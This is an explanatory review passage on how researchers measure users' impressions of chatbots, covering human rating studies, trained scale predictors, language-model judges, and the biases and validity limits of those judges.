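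For the check against users, 1,101 people chatted for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of these behaviours and the other to show few. Participants then answered four questions about how human the chatbot seemed. The average rating was 4 out of 5 for the first version and 3.25 for the second. The published test statistic implies that a random person from the first group gave a higher rating than a random person from the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

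The researchers also asked participants to describe the chatbot in a short paragraph, and a program estimated how far the wording treated it as a person. The difference was in the same direction and statistically significant, but much smaller. If all 1,101 people wrote a description, the corresponding figure is about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. People may rate a chatbot as humanlike on a questionnaire and still write about it much as they would about any other program.

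The experiment supports using the total count as a guide to how human a chatbot seems, at least when the difference between versions is large. It doesn't test the 14 behaviours separately, because the instructions changed them all at once. Most of the effect might come from only some of them, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming to have a body. Participants also rated only one kind of impression. To learn which behaviours make users feel understood and which make them suspicious, researchers would have to change one behaviour at a time and ask about trust, attentiveness and humanness after each conversation.

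## Predicting ratings on many scales with trained models and language-model judges

A developer who changes a chatbot every day can't recruit 32 people to fill in 13 scales each time, so researchers have tried to predict people's ratings on each scale automatically. FED, an early attempt, used DialoGPT's probabilities without further training. Later teams trained a model for each scale, and more recent teams ask a large language model for the ratings.

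### Training one model per scale

*FineD-Eval* combines three small models that read a whole conversation and score its coherence, likability and topic depth. Its developers chose scales on which human raters agreed with one another and whose ratings correlated above 0.75 with the overall rating. They left out consistency, on which raters agreed least. Requiring a high correlation with the overall rating also favours scales that add little information beyond it.

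No human ratings go into the training. Instead, a program sorts conversations between people into better and worse examples of each quality, using rules such as these:

- For coherence, a real conversation is better than the same conversation with its messages in random order.
- For likability, a conversation is better if the speakers rarely contradict each other, or if every message sounds positive.
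- For topic depth, a conversation is better if few of its messages follow logically from one another, which suggests that each adds something new.

Each model gives a conversation a score s between 0 and 1. In training it scores a better and a worse example, and incurs a penalty unless the better one leads by at least 0.1:

penalty = max(0, 0.1 − (s_better − s_worse))

(The published formula has the opposite sign, which would teach the model to prefer the worse example and is presumably a misprint.)

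The sorting rules are crude. In one example of a "dislikable" conversation, a worker asks for a day off to see the dentist and the boss agrees to find cover. Nobody is unpleasant, but no message sounds positive.

Even so, the models did well on the ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi had collected to test FED. The combined version had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with overall ratings, compared with 0.44 for the best version of FED. It reached 0.58 for coherence, 0.65 for likability and 0.66 for topic depth. But among the separate models, only the topic-depth model clearly did best on its own quality, with correlations of 0.57 for topic depth and 0.23 for coherence. The coherence model correlated almost as highly with likability ratings (0.48) as with coherence ratings (0.53).

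On two other sets of conversations, the average correlation fell to about 0.2. Conversations in the first set, from a competition, were more than twice as long, so some had to be truncated to fit the models. Human raters also agreed less about them. The second set came from See and colleagues' experiment, in which the person who had chatted gave the ratings. The combined model's predictions correlated at 0.21 with ratings of how well the chatbot listened and at 0.19 with ratings of enjoyment. One person's rating is noisier than the average of five readers' ratings, which accounts for some of the drop. The models may also be worse at predicting how users felt about a conversation than what readers noticed in it.

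Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023) collected far more human judgments for *DiQAD*, a published set of about 100,000 Chinese conversations from a Baidu service where people pay experts to answer questions about phones, relationships, the law and other subjects. Annotators considered six of Finch and Choi's qualities but gave each conversation a single label. A conversation scored 0 if it failed on grammar, relevance, consistency or empathy, 1 if it passed on these but was not both informative and proactive, and 2 if it met every requirement. The team rejected a 1 to 5 scale because annotators agreed less when they used it.

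A model trained on DiQAD rates a conversation 0, 1 or 2 from its text. A developer can't tell from a score of 0 whether the replies were irrelevant or cold. DiQAD also has no chatbot conversations, so a model can't learn from it what a typical chatbot fault looks like. Zhao and colleagues tested the language models ChatGPT and ChatGLM in 2023 and concluded that they were poor at picking out the best conversations.

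### Predicting impressions from voice, words and movement

Wei (2025), in *Study on Multimodal User Impressions Recognition for Non-Task Dialogue Systems*, tried to predict participants' own impressions of a conversation. Sixty participants talked to an animated character while a hidden operator chose its lines, then rated 18 impressions from 1 to 8. Wei's first experiment covered three of these: how well coordinated, how awkward and how friendly the conversation felt.

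Wei divided each conversation into exchanges, each with one line from the character and the person's answer. For every exchange, software extracted 88 numbers describing the person's voice, 785 describing their words and 78 describing their face and body movements. A neural network processed the exchanges in order and predicted the final rating.

The best networks had typical errors of 1.7 points for coordination, 2.0 for awkwardness and 1.7 for friendliness, compared with 1.8, 2.4 and 2.0 for the hidden operator, who also guessed the person's ratings. (These figures are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.) The networks' lead is less impressive because each of their figures is the best of 15 combinations of network and input, tested on only 60 conversations. A network also learns what rating people usually give, while an operator may use the scale differently. The comparison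 needs to include a program that always guesses the average rating, which might do nearly as well.

Adding face and body data to the words reduced the error in predicting awkwardness for all three types of network. A program that reads only a transcript doesn't have this data.

### How a language-model judge works

A language-model judge needs no training on ratings. The researcher writes a prompt that defines the scale, adds the conversation and asks for a score. A prompt for attentiveness might read:

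> Below is a conversation between a user and a chatbot. Rate only the chatbot.
>
> Attentiveness: the chatbot took an interest in the user, followed up on what they told it and remembered it.
>
> 1 = ignored the user throughout, 3 = attentive some of the time, 5 = attentive throughout.
>
> Give your reasons in two sentences. Then write "Score:" and one whole number from 1 to 5.
>
> (The full conversation goes here.)

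A program sends this prompt for every conversation and reads the score from the reply. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different scores. Researchers can run it several times and average the results, so scores of 4, 3, 4, 4 and 5 become 4.0. They can also set the randomness to zero, as Finch and colleagues did when they had GPT-3.5 apply behaviour labels. Both methods make the score more reliable, but neither removes a bias that affects every run.

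To check a judge, researchers compare its scores with people's ratings, one scale at a time. Suppose that people rated five conversations for trust and a judge scored them too:

| Conversation | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's rating | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge's average score | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Rank by people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank by judge | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

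If d is the difference between the two ranks of a conversation and n is the number of conversations, the Spearman correlation (when there are no ties) is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. On average, the judge's ratings were one point higher than people's, a difference that rank correlation doesn't measure.

### Ten scales rated by the people who chatted

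The twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge, in 2025, tested judges against users' own ratings. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 120 test conversations between six students and six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each conversation had a set topic, such as finding an apartment or persuading someone to accept late homework, and lasted about 15 turns. The students then rated ten qualities. Two teams competed against the organisers' baseline, a single prompt for the language model Llama-3-8B. The table shows the Spearman correlations between each team's main entry and the students' ratings.

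| Scale | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Not repetitive | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |

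With 120 conversations, chance alone could easily produce a correlation between −0.18 and 0.18. All three entries predicted the overall rating to some extent, but none predicted empathy, and only one predicted trust at all.

The organisers ranked the entries by average absolute correlation, because some participants might have scored a scale backwards. The baseline ranked first with 0.168. With the signs kept, the averages drop to 0.12 for the baseline, 0.06 for Team 1 and 0.09 for Team 2, which reverses the order of the two teams.

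The baseline's prompt also defined some qualities differently from the students' questionnaire. Students rated curiosity by how much the chatbot had tried to get to know them, but the prompt defined it as exploring the topic further. Proactivity meant moving between topics in the questionnaire and anticipating the user's needs in the prompt. The prompt also defined skill and talent in almost identical words. Some of the low correlations may therefore be due to the prompt's wording rather than the baseline's judgment.

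The organisers also allowed only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so we can learn little from the results about the best judges available. With six students, one generous rater could shift a sixth of the data in a way that no judge could predict. But every automatic entry favoured the chatbot from Mistral while the students ranked it significantly lower, and differences between raters don't easily explain this.

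### Judges and the ABC-Eval labels

It should be easier for a model to judge whether a chatbot contradicted itself than whether it was trustworthy. In 2023, Finch and colleagues had GPT-3.5 apply nine of the yes-or-no ABC-Eval labels to 1,634 chatbot replies, one label and one reply at a time. They compared its labels with those of two people who had labelled the same replies. The table shows F1, which is high only if a rater marks most of the replies that a person marked and few others. The last two columns give the number of replies that each marked.

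| Label | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, another person | Marked by GPT-3.5 | Marked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 0.19 | 0.70 | 146 | 618 |
| Lack of empathy | 0.27 | 0.52 | 396 | 231 |
| Factual error | 0.41 | 0.68 | 146 | 122 |
| Repetition | 0.33 | 0.59 | 148 | 129 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.21 | 0.44 | 250 | 101 |
| Ignores the user | 0.25 | 0.62 | 696 | 170 |

GPT-3.5 marked replies as ignoring the user four times as often as a person did, and as empathetic a quarter as often. It also missed information from earlier in conversations. After a user had mentioned a younger brother, the chatbot asked whether the user was older than the brother, and GPT-3.5 didn't mark the question as repetitive. The researchers found that the instructions and examples that had helped human annotators didn't suit the model, so a questionnaire that works well for people may not work well as a prompt.

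GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer judges do better, though not all of them. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, o4-mini agreed moderately with people, but Claude Opus 4 reached correlations of only 0.22 for consistency and 0.18 for collaborativeness. A strong general model may still be a poor judge of a particular quality, so researchers have to check each judge on each scale. The savings make these checks worthwhile, since in 2023 GPT-3.5 cost about 2 cents per label for each conversation, while people cost between 29 cents and $1.96.

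### Which scales judges predict well

Newer studies mostly compare judges with people who read the conversations. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* reports that in emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, GPT-4o's empathy scores correlated at 0.65 with the average of three readers, but its scores for ethical guidance correlated at only 0.34. *StoryMI* (2026) tested judges on machine-written therapy conversations and found correlations below 0.10 for empathy, coherence and naturalness, 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress. Judges also failed to predict how well the conversations followed the therapeutic method, and noisy human ratings can't explain this failure because the raters agreed closely (a kappa of 0.79).

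Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar split on 50 samples of everyday conversation in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026). Its scores had a correlation with people's scores above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information, but only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style. Judges generally do best on qualities that a reader could point to in the text, such as repetition, relevance and depth. They do worse on trust and style, and their results on empathy range from good to useless.

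Some of this range probably depends on how much the conversations differ. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a judge gave Japanese empathetic conversations nearly perfect marks. On some scales it gave full marks throughout, so no correlation could be calculated for them. Where scores varied, they mostly had moderate or strong correlations with crowd workers' scores.

High correlations on every scale can also be a sign of a halo effect. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) found very high correlations between human and language-model ratings, with no clear difference between categories. The researchers took this as evidence that the models closely reproduce human judgment, but a halo effect in both people and models would produce the same result.

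A judge that is mediocre on single conversations can still rank systems fairly well. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which covers conversations with coding assistants, a judge agreed only moderately with people on coherence (a kappa of 0.51). Yet when people clearly told two systems apart, the judge put them in the same order 84.3% of the time. Averaging over conversations helps, as it does with human raters, unless the judge consistently favours one system, as the entries in the 2025 challenge favoured Mistral's chatbot.

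### Judges and the users themselves

Predicting a particular user's ratings is harder than matching readers' ratings. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 chatbot replies that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 during Chinese conversations about planning trips, meals, gifts and study. Scores from five ordinary language-model judges had Spearman correlations of 0.11 to 0.16 with the users' ratings. The correlation rose to 0.37 when the researchers gave a judge a summary of how the same user had rated other conversations and adjusted its scores to that user's rating habits.

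Most of this gain came from information about the user. A much simpler method, which copied the rating from a similar moment in the user's history, reached 0.35. But the full judge was better at finding replies that dissatisfied the user, with an F1 of 0.37 against 0.24.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), judges predicted whether people would like parts of personalised research reports. Four models did no better than always giving the more common answer, even though they had six examples and the same background material as the users. The task is similar to predicting one person's satisfaction with a chatbot, although research reports are not chat.

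*AttuneBench* asked 11 recent models to predict what participants had reported about 200 emotional conversations. Every model was better at predicting what participants thought the chatbot had done (at least 83% correct) than what they would have liked it to do (77% to 83%). Given two possible replies, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the participant's preferred one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the 11 models tended to rank replies in the opposite order to the participants. Most models didn't improve when they also received the participant's personality profile and mood before the conversation.

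### Biases and attempts to correct them

Length affects language-model judges more than people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the judges' ratings of how wordy each model was correlated at 0.87 with the number of words it wrote. People's ratings correlated at only 0.44, perhaps because they also considered whether the extra words were useful.

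Earlier researchers found that judges comparing two answers favour long ones and those written by models from their own family. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found neither bias when judges marked exam answers against a detailed list of what each point was worth. Without the list, the judges gave higher scores and agreed less with each other. This remedy is harder to apply to chat, because nobody can list what makes a conversation trustworthy as exactly as an examiner can list the steps of a correct proof.

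Judges are also sensitive to the order of the options and the framing of the question, according to research reviewed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Researchers usually shuffle the options to counter order effects, as in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). Judges also rarely choose a tie. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people chose "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while two judges did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. A judge may therefore report a small preference where people have none.

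The biggest concern for a multi-scale questionnaire is that scores may cluster across scales. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this halo effect in 12 language-model judges marking essays. It used the correlation that remains between scores for different qualities after allowing for how good the essay is. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. It is unclear whether the judges are worse than people, because the same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calculation and 0.36 to 0.59 under another, and the researchers warn against comparing such figures between studies.

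The standard remedy is to ask about one quality per prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used this method for its main tests, while the challenge baseline asked for all ten scores at once.

Asking specific questions can also improve predictions of an overall rating. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a language model asked to rate overall satisfaction directly did worse than a constant guess. The researchers then had it answer eight narrower questions and trained a small model to predict each human judge's overall rating from the answers. These predictions had about half the error of the constant guess and accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the ratings. The method first needs ratings from those same judges, so it reduces human work but doesn't eliminate it.

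### Can a judge report a feeling it did not have?

A user who rates trust reports how much they trust the chatbot. A judge that reads the transcript didn't have the conversation, so its trust score can only be a prediction of what the user would report. Publishing such scores as "users' trust" mislabels them, even when they are close to the users' own ratings.

The evidence largely supports the usual reply that human readers face the same limit. Five annotators in Wei's study watched recordings and rated how much each participant seemed to enjoy every exchange. They agreed well with one another, but their average ratings correlated at only 0.05 with how friendly the participant later said the conversation had felt. The participants' own ratings of each exchange correlated at 0.29 with that later rating, which is still low.

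Readers are not clearly better than models at predicting users' preferences, either. In *AttuneBench*, three people read seven conversations and picked the participant's preferred reply between 50% and 72% of the time, a range that includes the best model's result. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, readers chose which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. Language-model judges agreed with the readers 59% of the time, more often than the readers agreed with each other (47%).

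This reply justifies replacing a reader with a judge on scales where the judge has passed a check, but not replacing users' own ratings of trust or enjoyment, because readers were already a poor substitute for users on those scales.

Part of the problem is that people don't always put their feelings into words. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) had five AI interviewers question 450 people about weight, Asian American identity and AI at work, then repeated the studies with simulated participants. Across the 15 studies, the simulations were good at predicting observable measures such as the number of leading questions, with correlations from 0.74 to almost 1. The correlations were lower for comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67), which people reported themselves but a judge rated in the simulated interviews. These lower correlations reflect the simulation's errors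 as well as the judge's.

The researchers then read the interviews with the lowest comfort ratings. Simulated participants tended to tell the interviewer they didn't want to discuss something. Real people more often kept answering, then reported the question with a button or left a note in the survey afterwards. A person or program given only the transcripts could not have seen those notes.
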